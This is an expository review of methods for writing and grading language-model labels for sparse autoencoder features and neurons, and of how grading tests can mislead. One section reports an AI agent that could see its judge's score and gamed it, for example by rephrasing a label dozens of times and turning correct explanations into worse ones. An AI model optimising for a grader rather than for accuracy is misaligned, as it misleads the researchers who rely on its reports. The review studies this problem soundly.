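The top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons, had patterns just as often, in 82% of sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the layout of BERT's activation space. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be similar. Each dataset also occupies its own part of the space, so the furthest sentences differ from one dataset to the next. A coherent set of top activations is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents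 anything. The annotators may also have seen some patterns that weren't there, since one found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

Some directions kept a meaning across datasets. For common words, the team checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, this was true of 23 to 30% of word-neuron pairs. It was true in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce.

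SAE features should be less prone to this illusion. A BERT neuron has some activation on every sentence, so a researcher can list its ten most activating sentences in any dataset. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, and if a corpus lacks its concept, the researcher will see little or no activity. But the mix of texts still affects the labels of features with several meanings. In a corpus of cookbooks, the feature in the example would get the label "recipe quantities".

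### Writing several labels

An obvious remedy is to allow more than one label. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, first sort a feature's activating texts into groups and then label each group separately. Their method, PRISM, has four steps:

1. It runs web text through the subject model in excerpts of 512 tokens and takes 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of the feature's average activation.
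2. A separate model turns each excerpt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard clustering algorithm (k-means) sorts the embeddings into five groups.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes a label for each group from its 20 strongest excerpts, with the most active tokens in brackets.
4. The software embeds the five labels and averages the similarity of every pair. A low average suggests that the feature is polysemantic.

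How much of a feature's activity falls in the top 1% of excerpts depends on how often the feature fires. The top 1% contains all the activity of a feature that fires on one excerpt in 200, including any weak second meaning, but leaves out nearly all the activity of a neuron that fires on half of all excerpts.

To grade a label, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it, and the software compares the feature's activity on them with its activity on 1,000 random texts. The score is an AUC, the chance that a text written for the label activates the feature more than a random text does. A correct label for a minor meaning loses nothing on this test, because the feature should fire on texts about that meaning too. Kopf and colleagues scored about 60 units in each of four models. They compared PRISM with OpenAI's 2023 labels for GPT-2 XL, and for the other models with a later method that also considers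 a feature's effect on the output:

| Units | Best of five PRISM labels | Average PRISM label | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column overstates PRISM's advantage, because the best of five scores will usually beat a single score even when the labels are no better. As a control, the team gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons. The best of five still averaged 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's real labels. With the real PRISM labels, the best of five averaged 0.85, so at least one of the five usually describes something the neuron responds to. But the average PRISM label was no better than the single label it would replace.

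PRISM had no advantage on SAE features, even when scored by the best of its five labels. This may be because most of these features have only one meaning, in which case extra labels would add little. Consistent with this, the Gemma features had the most similar sets of labels. The test may also be poorly suited to sparse features. The printed formula gives no credit for ties, so a feature that activates on neither text counts as a failure, which could explain average scores below 0.5.

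*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers several explanations of a feature and tests each one. GPT-5 reads the ten text snippets that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature, and the software measures whether it does. GPT-5 then accepts the explanation, rejects it, refines it or tries another text. If GPT-5 accepts several explanations that don't overlap, the final description includes all of them.

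The team compared this method with Neuronpedia's single labels on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. GPT-5 wrote the explanations for both. New sentences based on the SAGE descriptions activated the features more often in all 12 layers. In one layer, the success rate was 67%, compared with 12% for Neuronpedia's labels. The SAGE descriptions also predicted activations on held-out text at least as well in every layer, though the gains were usually smaller.

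Han and colleagues don't report separate scores for polysemantic features, so these gains can't be attributed to the handling of multiple meanings. Many of their examples show labels becoming narrower instead. Neuronpedia had labelled one feature as negative contractions with "n't", but the tests showed that it responds to "can't" and not to "won't" or "don't". Raising the number of starting explanations from 5 to 15 improved the prediction score only from 0.648 to 0.667.

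SAGE would probably also miss the recipes in the example. It bases its four explanations on the ten strongest snippets, which are all legal, so all four would concern legal text. Even if GPT-5 proposed recipes, a sentence would pass the evaluation only if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest of those ten snippets. If recipes activate the feature a quarter as strongly as citations, a correct description of them would fail.

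### Rare triggers and dominant features

A test can also miss a second meaning because it is rare. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set will probably contain neither. The label "Socrates" then gets perfect accuracy, because the judge correctly answers "no" every time.

Most detection tests avoid this by adding snippets that activate the feature, but an uneven split between meanings is still a problem. Suppose Los Angeles accounts for 5% of the activating snippets. A test with five activating snippets will include none about Los Angeles 77% of the time. A test with 100 will almost certainly include some, but a label that omits Los Angeles lowers balanced accuracy by only about 0.025.

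Zhang and Wang's method, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), replaces yes-or-no questions with rankings. An explainer reads the 20 sequences that activate the feature most strongly and writes a one-sentence label of at most 15 words. The software sorts other sequences into groups with high, medium and low activation. For each question, the judge sees one sequence from each group and uses the label to rank the three by activation. The score is the share of questions with all three in the right order, and random guessing would average one in six.

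DAME catches mistakes about activation strength that other tests miss. In a trial with 80 artificial features, researchers compared a correct description of each feature with one that swapped the high and medium activations. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

However, DAME can expose a second meaning only if that meaning turns up among the stronger activations, so it would miss the one in the legal example. The high and medium groups would contain citations, and the low group would contain recipes or text that doesn't activate the feature. Ranking by the label "legal citations" would correctly put the recipe last, so omitting the second meaning wouldn't lower the score. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that a good score doesn't prove that a feature has a single meaning.

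The "dominance" in the name refers to how the method chooses features. A feature's dominance on a token is its share of the total activation of all features:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

The method averages this share over many tokens, ranks the features by it, and samples equally from each quarter of the ranking. A plain average over the dictionary would weight every feature equally, although a few contribute disproportionately to the activation. In the median SAE, the ten features that fire most often account for 7.8% of the activation on an input, even though the dictionaries contain thousands of features.

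Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The gap is small but appeared in 65% of the SAEs. It was largest, at five to six points, for two designs that fix the number of active features, and was not significant for two others. Mistral 7B wrote and judged the labels in the main experiment, but the gap persisted in a test that crossed two explainers with two judges on six SAEs. It also persisted when explanations could be longer and in comparisons of features that fire equally often.

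A low score could mean that a feature has one meaning that is hard to put into words. To test without a language model whether features actually mix meanings, Zhang and Wang trained 105 SAEs on artificial activations built from 128 known concepts. In 71 of the SAEs, the dominant features were significantly less tied to a single concept than the other features. This supports the idea that dominant features mix meanings, at least in artificial data.

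Dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and features in the most dominant quarter had on average 1.64 times as many redundant partners as features overall. In one pair, from an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Adding either feature's direction to the model's activations usually made the same next word more likely. Even if both labels were accurate, they would make one effect on the model look like two separate concepts.

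People who trace an output back to the features that contributed to it will encounter the dominant features most often. On average, these features' labels are slightly less reliable than the score for the whole dictionary suggests.

### One unnamed meaning or an invented split

A feature that seems to have several unrelated meanings may have a single meaning that nobody has named. For example, a feature that fires on "347 U.S. 483" and "2 tbsp. butter" might be responding to legal citations and recipe quantities, or to any number followed by an abbreviation and another number or word. If all the activating snippets are citations and recipes, they fit both descriptions. Telling the two apart requires text with the same form but a different subject, such as "6 ft. fence". If the feature fires on that too, "legal citations and recipe quantities" is wrong, and the label should describe the form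 of the text.

One of Han and colleagues' features shows how hard this can be to decide. Their method gave it two descriptions, one for the word "amnesty" and one for "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". All four words contain an "m" followed closely by "st", which looks like a single spelling pattern. But the feature did not respond to "Amsterdam" or "hamster", so any single rule would have to be more complicated.

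Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that many features that seem to mix unrelated meanings are responding to a single word. A neuron that fires on both river banks and savings banks may be responding to the word "bank". They compared activations for 407 ambiguous words in nine language models. Two uses of the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than two different words with the same meaning. In SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18 to 36% of the features active on these words hardly distinguished between their senses, and a GPT-2 dictionary four times as large was no better at separating them.

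If a feature responds to the word "bank" whatever its meaning, "the word 'bank'" is both a tidy label and a correct one. But this explains only some of the cases. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard measure of polysemanticity for this effect in GPT-2, only 6.5 to 10.4% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic were no longer flagged. They call this a conservative lower bound and accept that some neurons do mix unrelated meanings.

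Ait Hou and Hwa also give a real example of a tidy label that is wrong. Neuronpedia describes a GPT-2 feature as "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but the feature fires on 47.5% of their inputs. It responds about equally to both senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the feature encodes word form. That conclusion is hard to accept because the feature responds to so many different words. It may have no simple description.

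The opposite error is to split a feature that has only one meaning. PRISM always makes five groups, whether or not the feature has five meanings. Kopf and colleagues say that the labels for a feature with one meaning will resemble one another, and that the similarity score will show this. That works for one of their examples, a feature that fires on units of time, where most of the groups got nearly the same label.

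Clustering works less well when one pattern occurs in texts on many subjects. Suppose a feature fires on commands such as "add", "click" and "lift". The clustering uses embeddings of whole excerpts, so it may put recipes, software manuals and exercise routines in separate clusters. The five labels would then differ, and the feature would look polysemantic. Grading would not reveal the mistake, because new texts written to fit "cooking instructions" or "software instructions" would also contain commands and activate the feature.

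Some of the variety may also come from wrong labels. The five labels for a Llama neuron were often nearly as different from one another as labels taken from unrelated neurons. The average Llama label scored 0.52, close to chance, so many of the supposed meanings probably don't activate the neurons at all, though the neurons could also be highly polysemantic.

As a check on PRISM, one co-author labelled the groups for six features without seeing Gemini's labels and rated how mixed each feature was. The ratings agreed well with the similarity scores. But the co-author worked from the five groups the algorithm had already made, so someone given recipes, manuals and exercise routines in separate groups would probably have called the feature mixed too.

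## Labels that miss a condition or an effect on the output

A feature can have a single meaning and still be hard to describe in a short noun phrase. Suppose a feature fires on the word "bank", but only in texts about rivers. All its top activations contain "bank", so an explainer that detects only this pattern will produce the label "the word 'bank'", which gives the right token but omits the condition. Features that fire only on such a combination are called compositional.

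Whether a detection test exposes the omission depends on the non-activating snippets. Assume that the judge applies each label literally, that 0.1% of random snippets contain "bank" and that 1% are about rivers. The balanced accuracies are then:

| Label | Random negatives | Negatives with "bank" in other contexts | Negatives about rivers without "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The word 'bank'" | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
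| "Rivers" | 0.995 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "The word 'bank' in texts about rivers" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the negatives are random text, the incomplete label loses almost no score, just as "years 2000 and 2001" did. If every negative contains "bank" in another context, such as savings, the judge accepts them all and the score falls to $(1+0)/2 = 0.5$. The label "rivers" is also wrong but gets a perfect score on these same negatives, so a fair test needs near misses for each part of the combination.

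A missing condition is easier to detect when the label names a common word. Paulo and colleagues observe that labels identifying the token but not its context can score high on fuzzing and lower on detection, especially for common tokens. Suppose a feature fires on "the" only before superlatives, as in "the best", and its label is "the word 'the'". If 80% of random snippets contain "the", the detection score is $(1+0.2)/2 = 0.6$. In fuzzing, the marks might fall on "the" in only 5% of non-activating items, for a score of 0.975. A large gap between the two scores therefore suggests that the label is missing a condition.

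SAE training can also create exceptions. If one feature fires on words that start with S and another on "short", the SAE can use fewer active features by switching off the general one whenever "short" appears. The label "words that start with S" is then wrong about "short", and the top activations don't show this exception.

People overlook conditions too. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a feature from a one-layer model that was active on "growing". According to its machine-written label, the feature fires on verbs about the passage of time that apply to the first person, a condition the human label missed. The only evidence for this condition, however, is the machine's label and one text that fits it.

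### Logical formulas as labels

Researchers were writing conditions into labels before they began using language models for labeling. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described neurons with logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

Their main example was an image classifier that recognises scenes. They used a set of images in which people had marked 1,105 concepts, and counted a neuron as active on the 0.5% of pixels where its activation was highest. They scored each concept by the intersection over union (IoU) between its marked pixels and the neuron's active pixels. They kept the ten best concepts, combined each with another concept using AND, OR or NOT, kept the ten best results, and repeated this until the combinations reached a maximum length.

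Across 512 neurons, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. One neuron's label changed from "bullring" (IoU 0.05) to a list of sports fields that excluded football fields (IoU 0.17). These figures are still low. If a formula and a neuron cover equally large areas, an IoU of 0.099 means that only 18% of each area overlaps with the other.

Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas of 128 neurons and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Only 10 of the 128 had a formula of the "this but not that" kind, the closest match to the river-bank feature. Many of the others used OR to approximate a concept missing from the list. For instance, one neuron detected vertical rails, which nobody had marked in the images, so its formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

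Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, using the presence of words and parts of speech as concepts. One neuron fired when "nobody" appeared in the second sentence and favoured the answer "contradiction". When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly answered "contradiction". In the image classifier, turning non-blue water blue changed the output from "swimming hole" to "grotto", which supports the "NOT blue" condition. These cases are hand-picked, and the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) criticises the lack of any systematic validation that the formulas are grounded.

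No language model writes or grades these formulas, so they avoid the circularity that arises when language models do both. But the list of concepts causes a similar problem, because neither the search nor the score can detect a condition that isn't on the list.

### The cost of longer labels

Longer formulas also distinguish neurons better. In the image classifier, 42% of single-concept labels belonged to only one neuron, compared with 97% of formulas with up to three concepts and all formulas with up to ten. Longer formulas could therefore reduce the kind of repetition that McCann counted, but much of the improvement may be an accident of the search. The 1,105 concepts allow more than ten billion formulas of length three, counting different orders separately, so small quirks of the data can give different formulas to two neurons that behave almost identically.

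Extra conditions can fit noise in the same way. Suppose a researcher has five snippets with "bank" that activate a feature and five that don't, and searches 2,000 irrelevant conditions, each with a one-half chance of holding in any given snippet. The chance that a given condition separates the two groups perfectly is $1/2^{10}$, so about two will do so by luck. With 20 snippets in each group, the expected number is about two in a billion. A condition found by searching therefore needs many close negatives, or a check on snippets that the search didn't use.

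Later work has improved the search. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) fits formulas to separate ranges of a neuron's activation, so they can describe weak activity as well as strong. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses the risk that a search that keeps only a few candidates will miss the best formula. But the formula that fits best may be the one that matches the most chance patterns in the data, so guaranteeing the best fit doesn't protect against noise.

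The image version also requires pictures with marked regions and, according to *CoSy* (2024), mainly suits convolutional neurons. For SAE features in language models, the closest counterpart is the format Ma and colleagues proposed, which divides a label into separate components. It needs no fixed list of concepts, but a judge, usually a language model, still has to decide whether each component applies to a text.

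Long labels are also hard to use. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that 3 of 50 labels were technically correct but impractical. One was 89 words long and listed weekday markers and time-range tokens, when the pattern was "temporal information in formal event announcements". That phrase includes both a kind of token and a context, so a label can state a condition and still be short.

A judge may apply a correct but qualified label less reliably than a simple one. Suppose the judge accepts only the 80% of river-bank snippets that are long enough to show they are about a river, and wrongly accepts 10% of the snippets in which "bank" has another meaning. Against random negatives, the full label then scores 0.90, while the incomplete label, "the word 'bank'", scores 0.9995. Against negatives that all contain "bank", the full label scores 0.85 and the incomplete one scores 0.50. So with the usual random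 negatives, adding a true condition can lower the score, which may be one reason why careful human labels sometimes score badly.

### Features that are easier to describe by their effect

For some features, the simplest description is what they make the subject model write next. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, but those places have no simple theme, and its label had a detection score of only 0.6. Describing this feature by its inputs is harder than describing its effect, because it means approximating all the computation that leads the model to expect a word about reputation.

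Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, developed two ways to label features by their effects. Vocabulary projection takes the feature's direction $v_f$ and computes

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts its last activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest entries in $w$ and suppresses those with the lowest. GPT-4o mini receives the top and bottom 50 tokens and writes a label.

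The other method, token change, measures the effect directly. The software runs 32 random prompts through the model, runs them again with the feature held at a high value, and averages the change in each token's score. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the tokens that changed most.

One of their features fires mainly on text about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Either description alone is misleading, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

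Gur-Arieh and colleagues read two labels for each of 100 Gemma features, one based on activating texts and the other on vocabulary projection. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the projection label described a more general concept, and for 13% the labels had no clear relation. All these labels had passed the tests described next, so the differences aren't simply due to bad labels.

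### How the labels do on each kind of test

In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The label passes if the first set activates the feature more on average. This test is lenient for compositional features. For example, if a feature activates on "bank" only when the sentence mentions a river, the incomplete label "the word 'bank'" would pass if just one of the first five sentences mentioned a river, because the unrelated sentences would not contain "bank".

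In the output test, the subject model continues openings such as "I think" while the software raises or lowers the feature's activation. The software does the same with two random features, and GPT-4o mini has to pick which of the three sets of texts matches the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. GPT-4o mini also wrote many of the labels, but the question has a known right answer, so it can't pass a label just because the label sounds plausible.

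The table gives pass rates in per cent for three groups of SAE features. The last column is for labels that GPT-4o mini wrote from the raw data of all three methods. (The residual stream carries a model's activations from layer to layer, and MLPs are one of the components that add to it.)

| Features | Test | Activating texts | Vocabulary projection | Token change | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
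| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | Input | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 62.7 |
| | Output | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 51.6 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | Input | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 60.4 |
| | Output | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 47.2 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | Input | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 50.2 |
| | Output | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.1 |

Labels from activating texts do far better on the input test. Output-centric labels have a smaller and less consistent advantage on the output test, where most of the gaps are within the margin of error. That advantage was clearer for Gemma 2's residual stream, where labels from vocabulary projection passed 56.5% of the time, those from token change 54.9% and those from activating texts 49.2%. Each kind of label also has an advantage on the test that resembles its evidence. For example, amplifying a feature tends to make the model write the tokens the feature promotes, which are the tokens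 output-centric labels summarise.

A better explainer seems to improve the input score more than the output score. *SAEExplainer* reports both scores for Neuronpedia's labels in six layers across three models. GPT-5's labels scored an average of 13 points higher on input than the default labels, which GPT-4o mini wrote, but only 3 points higher on output. Another approach labels features without using the texts. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a feature's direction into a language model and train the model's later layers to describe it. The trained model can then label features it hasn't seen before.

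### Where a feature reads and what it writes

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured features' input and output roles without written labels. Their input score is the share of a feature's top-activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens the feature promotes most. Their output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of those promoted tokens. In Gemma 2, few features scored high on both. High input scores were typical of early layers, and high output scores were typical of late layers. Middle layers scored low on both.

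One feature in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A layer 22 feature that promotes "hair" has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. It could still have a describable trigger. A feature that fired on "long, curly" just before "hair" would also have an input score of 0, because the words that activate it are not the words it promotes.

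Some effects don't correspond to any set of words. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights of the SAE and the subject model to find features that promote a coherent group of tokens. About a quarter of Gemma 2 features do this, though the share depends on thresholds they set partly by inspection. They also identified features that influence attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between tokens. In the median pair, removing a feature flagged as directing a token's attention changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature. An accurate label for such a feature might be "makes the current token attend to earlier names". Neither the texts that activate the feature nor the tokens it promotes would suggest that label.

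A feature's effect can also depend on which other features are active. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later computation can make features' effects reinforce or suppress one another, so a label based on amplifying one feature at a time may not hold when several are active.

### Why a test of firing cannot credit an effect

The standard tests check only whether a label predicts when a feature fires. The detection prompt that van der Ben and colleagues used describes the label as "a certain feature of text" and gives "male pronouns" and "text with negative sentiment" as examples. The score does not depend on how the feature affects what the subject model writes.

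In an SAE, the encoder weights determine when a feature fires, and separate decoder weights determine what it adds to the rebuilt activations. Suppose someone reversed the sign of the decoder weights for the feature that promotes "war". The feature would now suppress the word, and the label "makes the model write about war" would be false. But the recorded activations would stay the same, and so would the label's detection, fuzzing and simulation scores.

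A label about an effect can still earn some credit, because promoted words often come next in the text. If "war" appears in 30% of the activating snippets and 1% of the others, the label will score $(0.30 + 0.99)/2 = 0.645$ when the judge looks for that word. The score reflects how often the word appears near the feature's activity, and it would be the same if the feature had no effect on the output. A better formula wouldn't help, because even the metrics that passed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests measure only how well a label explains which inputs activate a unit. Their paper explicitly limits its comparison of metrics to such explanations.

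Adding a description of the effect can even lower a label's score on the input test. In one of their combined methods, Gur-Arieh and colleagues joined the labels from activating texts, vocabulary projection and token change. For the Llama features in the table, this raised the output pass rate from 49.6% to 55.5% but lowered the input pass rate from 56.4% to 39.1%, presumably because Gemini wrote some of its test sentences about the effect instead of the trigger. A researcher who kept whichever label did better on the input test would discard the one more informative about the feature's effect.

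## Labels selected or trained to please the grader

Researchers also use scores to choose and improve labels, so a flaw in the test can affect the labels. An explainer may write several labels for a feature and keep the one that scores highest, or revise a single label after each score. Researchers also train explainers on labels that scored well, or on older machine-written labels that they treat as correct.

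The highest-scoring label's score overstates its quality even when the test is unbiased. Suppose all the labels for a feature are equally good, with a true score of 0.70, and the test's random error has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the best of five labels will score about 0.76 on average, and the best of 25 about 0.80. In a second test on new snippets, the chosen label would score 0.70 on average.

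New snippets don't help if the test consistently scores the wrong label higher. In the river-bank example, an unreliable judge scored the incomplete label above the full one, so software that kept the higher-scoring label would discard the correct one almost every time.

### Keeping the best of 25

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of selection to label all 458,752 MLP neurons in a version of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini wrote many labels for each neuron from varying samples of its top activations, and a judge scored them by simulation. For one neuron, four of five labels scored between 0.01 and 0.28, while the fifth, a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. Selection helped in this case because only one label captured the pattern.

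The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the best of 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons. The original model would have needed about 150 attempts to match what the fine-tuned one achieved in 50. The published labels are the best of 25 from the fine-tuned model.

The team also fine-tuned the judge, a small Llama model, to predict activations from labels. It trained first on labels picked at random from the explainer's output, then on those that the first version of the judge had scored highest. The explainer and the judge therefore each learned from the other's output. Suppose the explainer tends to write "technical terms" for neurons that fire on computer code. The judge can learn to predict activity on code from that phrase, and the label will score well even though a person would also expect the neuron to fire on medical and legal terms. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned judge may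 give higher scores to labels that people find less interpretable.

Two results make this less worrying. On new snippets for 100 neurons, scores differed by only 0.04 on average. The machine labels also scored higher than a human expert's, by 0.61 to 0.55 with the fine-tuned judge and by 0.38 to 0.34 with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B model as the judge. The lead is proportionally similar with both judges, so habits that the explainer shares with the fine-tuned judge probably don't explain it. But the expert tried about three labels per neuron and the software tried 25, so the comparison partly reflects how much each of them searched.

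Neither result gives much evidence about labels that are too broad, because the test combined 20 top-activating snippets with only five random ones. Choi and colleagues tried the labels in a tool for investigating and steering the model, and found that the tool needed more precise labels and a score that measures precision.

### An agent that could see its score

An explainer can also improve a label by checking it against the subject model. In 2023, Bills and colleagues raised scores by having GPT-4 propose counterexamples and revise its label after seeing how the neuron responded. *NeuronScope* (2026) separates a neuron's different meanings and uses its activations to refine the descriptions. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that could run such checks, but the agent could also see the judge's score and came to rely on it.

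They started by manually reviewing delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. To pass, a label had to cover most of the feature's activity, be short, survive attempts to disprove it, have clear limits and mention any clear effect the feature had on the output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the output, three were hard to read and two were false. One of the false labels was "short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".

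This is a demanding standard. Delphi doesn't show its explainer which tokens a feature promotes, so seven of the failures concern information the explainer never had. The sample is also small. Even if the first 50 features are typical of this SAE, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 26% and 52%.

The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5 with a set of tools. It could look at weak as well as strong activations, write test sentences, see the promoted tokens, amplify the feature and request a score for its current label. Haiku also wrote the delphi labels and judged all the labels. For comparison, human interpretability researchers labelled the same features using Neuronpedia, where they could test their own prompts and amplify features. The results, in per cent, cover 27 features:

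| Source of labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score | Average | Features on which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 | 1 |

(Parkhamchuk and Payne's summary compares the experts' detection score of 58% with the other methods' averages. The experts' own average is 67.6%.)

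The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature and did no better than delphi, which makes a single attempt. On one feature it tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased the label 45 times seeking a 2% improvement, without investigating further. In several runs it found a correct explanation and then refined it into a worse one. It rarely amplified features, because what it learned that way didn't raise its score.

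As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like delphi's, which the judge rewarded. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both methods. They concluded that everything they had tried converged towards "gaming the scoring method".

They also cite a correlation of 0.81 between the agent's scores and delphi's as a sign that the two styles had converged. This is weak evidence, since two very different sets of labels could produce that correlation if some features are easier to describe than others. The records of what the agent did are more convincing. Still, the convergence was incomplete. The agent's labels were usually shorter and easier to read, and for one feature the agent correctly identified nouns related to television where delphi had named the preposition "on".

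### Why the experts' labels scored badly

Parkhamchuk and Payne believe that the experts' labels were better and that the judge penalised the qualifications in them. One feature strongly supports this. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. A judge that applied both labels literally would accept every "so far" snippet under either one. Its balanced accuracy on the expert's label would fall to 59% only if it also accepted about 80% of the non-activating snippets, and very few of those are likely to contain "thus far" or "to date", so the judge almost certainly misapplied the label.

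The expert wrote that another feature anticipates a next token related to applications. This label scored 55% on detection, against 85.5% for delphi's description of the input. Detection can't properly score a label about an effect on the output, so the result doesn't show that the expert was wrong.

The experts' labels may also have been worse at predicting activations. One label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance. It did well in manual tests, but whoever wrote it knew what "nonstandard" was meant to cover. If other people would misapply the label as Haiku did, it is a poor label, even if its author understood the feature well.

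The experts were only 1.6 points behind on the embedding score, which somewhat supports the view that the judge was at fault. This score presumably compares the meaning of a label with that of each snippet, without a judge applying the label as a rule. But it barely differed between methods, so it may just be insensitive.

The experts' goals probably matter too. Paulo and colleagues found that human labels scored about as well as machine labels, and the expert in the study by Choi and colleagues, who could see the scores, came fairly close to the machine. Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts wrote to satisfy the five quality criteria. Haiku's own labels may also have been easier for it to apply than theirs.

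The study shows a large gap, but it covers only 27 features, one SAE and one judge, which isn't enough to explain the gap. A direct test would be to give both sets of labels to people who wrote neither and see which set helps them predict the activations better.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the features limit how high any label can score. The best score on each feature averaged 91.6% across the five features with at least half of their activation on a single token, and 76.7% across the five most diffuse features. The experts' low scores are weak evidence for such a limit, because it would not make careful labels score far below the others. The script also scored higher than delphi and the agent, which suggests that those two had not reached the limit.

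### Machine labels as the answer key

Some newer explainers, like the SAEVerbalizer system of Meng and colleagues, don't read snippets at all but learn to put a feature's direction into words. *SAEExplainer* takes the same approach, and Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models this way. All three projects used Neuronpedia's machine-written labels for training. The table compares them with the explainer that Choi and colleagues trained, which does read snippets:

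| Explainer | Training target | Who wrote the reference labels | What it trained on | How it was graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Labels with the highest simulation scores | GPT-4o mini | Randomly chosen neurons | Simulation by a fine-tuned Llama model |
| Li and colleagues | Neuronpedia labels | Language models, through Neuronpedia | SAE features from all layers of Llama 3.1 8B | Similarity to the reference, judged by GPT-4.1 mini, and simulation |
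| *SAEExplainer* | Neuronpedia labels, then labels whose test texts activate the feature most | GPT-4o mini | In the second stage, only features for which some label works and the candidates differ | The feature's response to texts written from the label, and a test of its effect on output |
| Meng and colleagues | Neuronpedia labels that pass a filter | Language models, through Neuronpedia | Only features with consistent snippets and a specific, matching label | Agreement with the reference, judged by Qwen3 30B |

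The quality of the reference labels is a serious problem. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B and found no coherent pattern in the top activations for 155 of them. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for only 23 of the other 45, or 11.5% of the 200 sampled features.

Because of this, Meng and colleagues used Qwen3 30B to filter the labels before training. Qwen rated how consistent each feature's snippets were and how specific the label was, and the label had to fit at least seven-eighths of the snippets. The test features had to pass the same filter, and the same Qwen model then graded the new labels. A label that Qwen wrongly accepted could therefore be used as a training target or as the correct answer in the test. The team checked 50 of the filtered pairs by hand and found them generally sound, so such errors may be uncommon.

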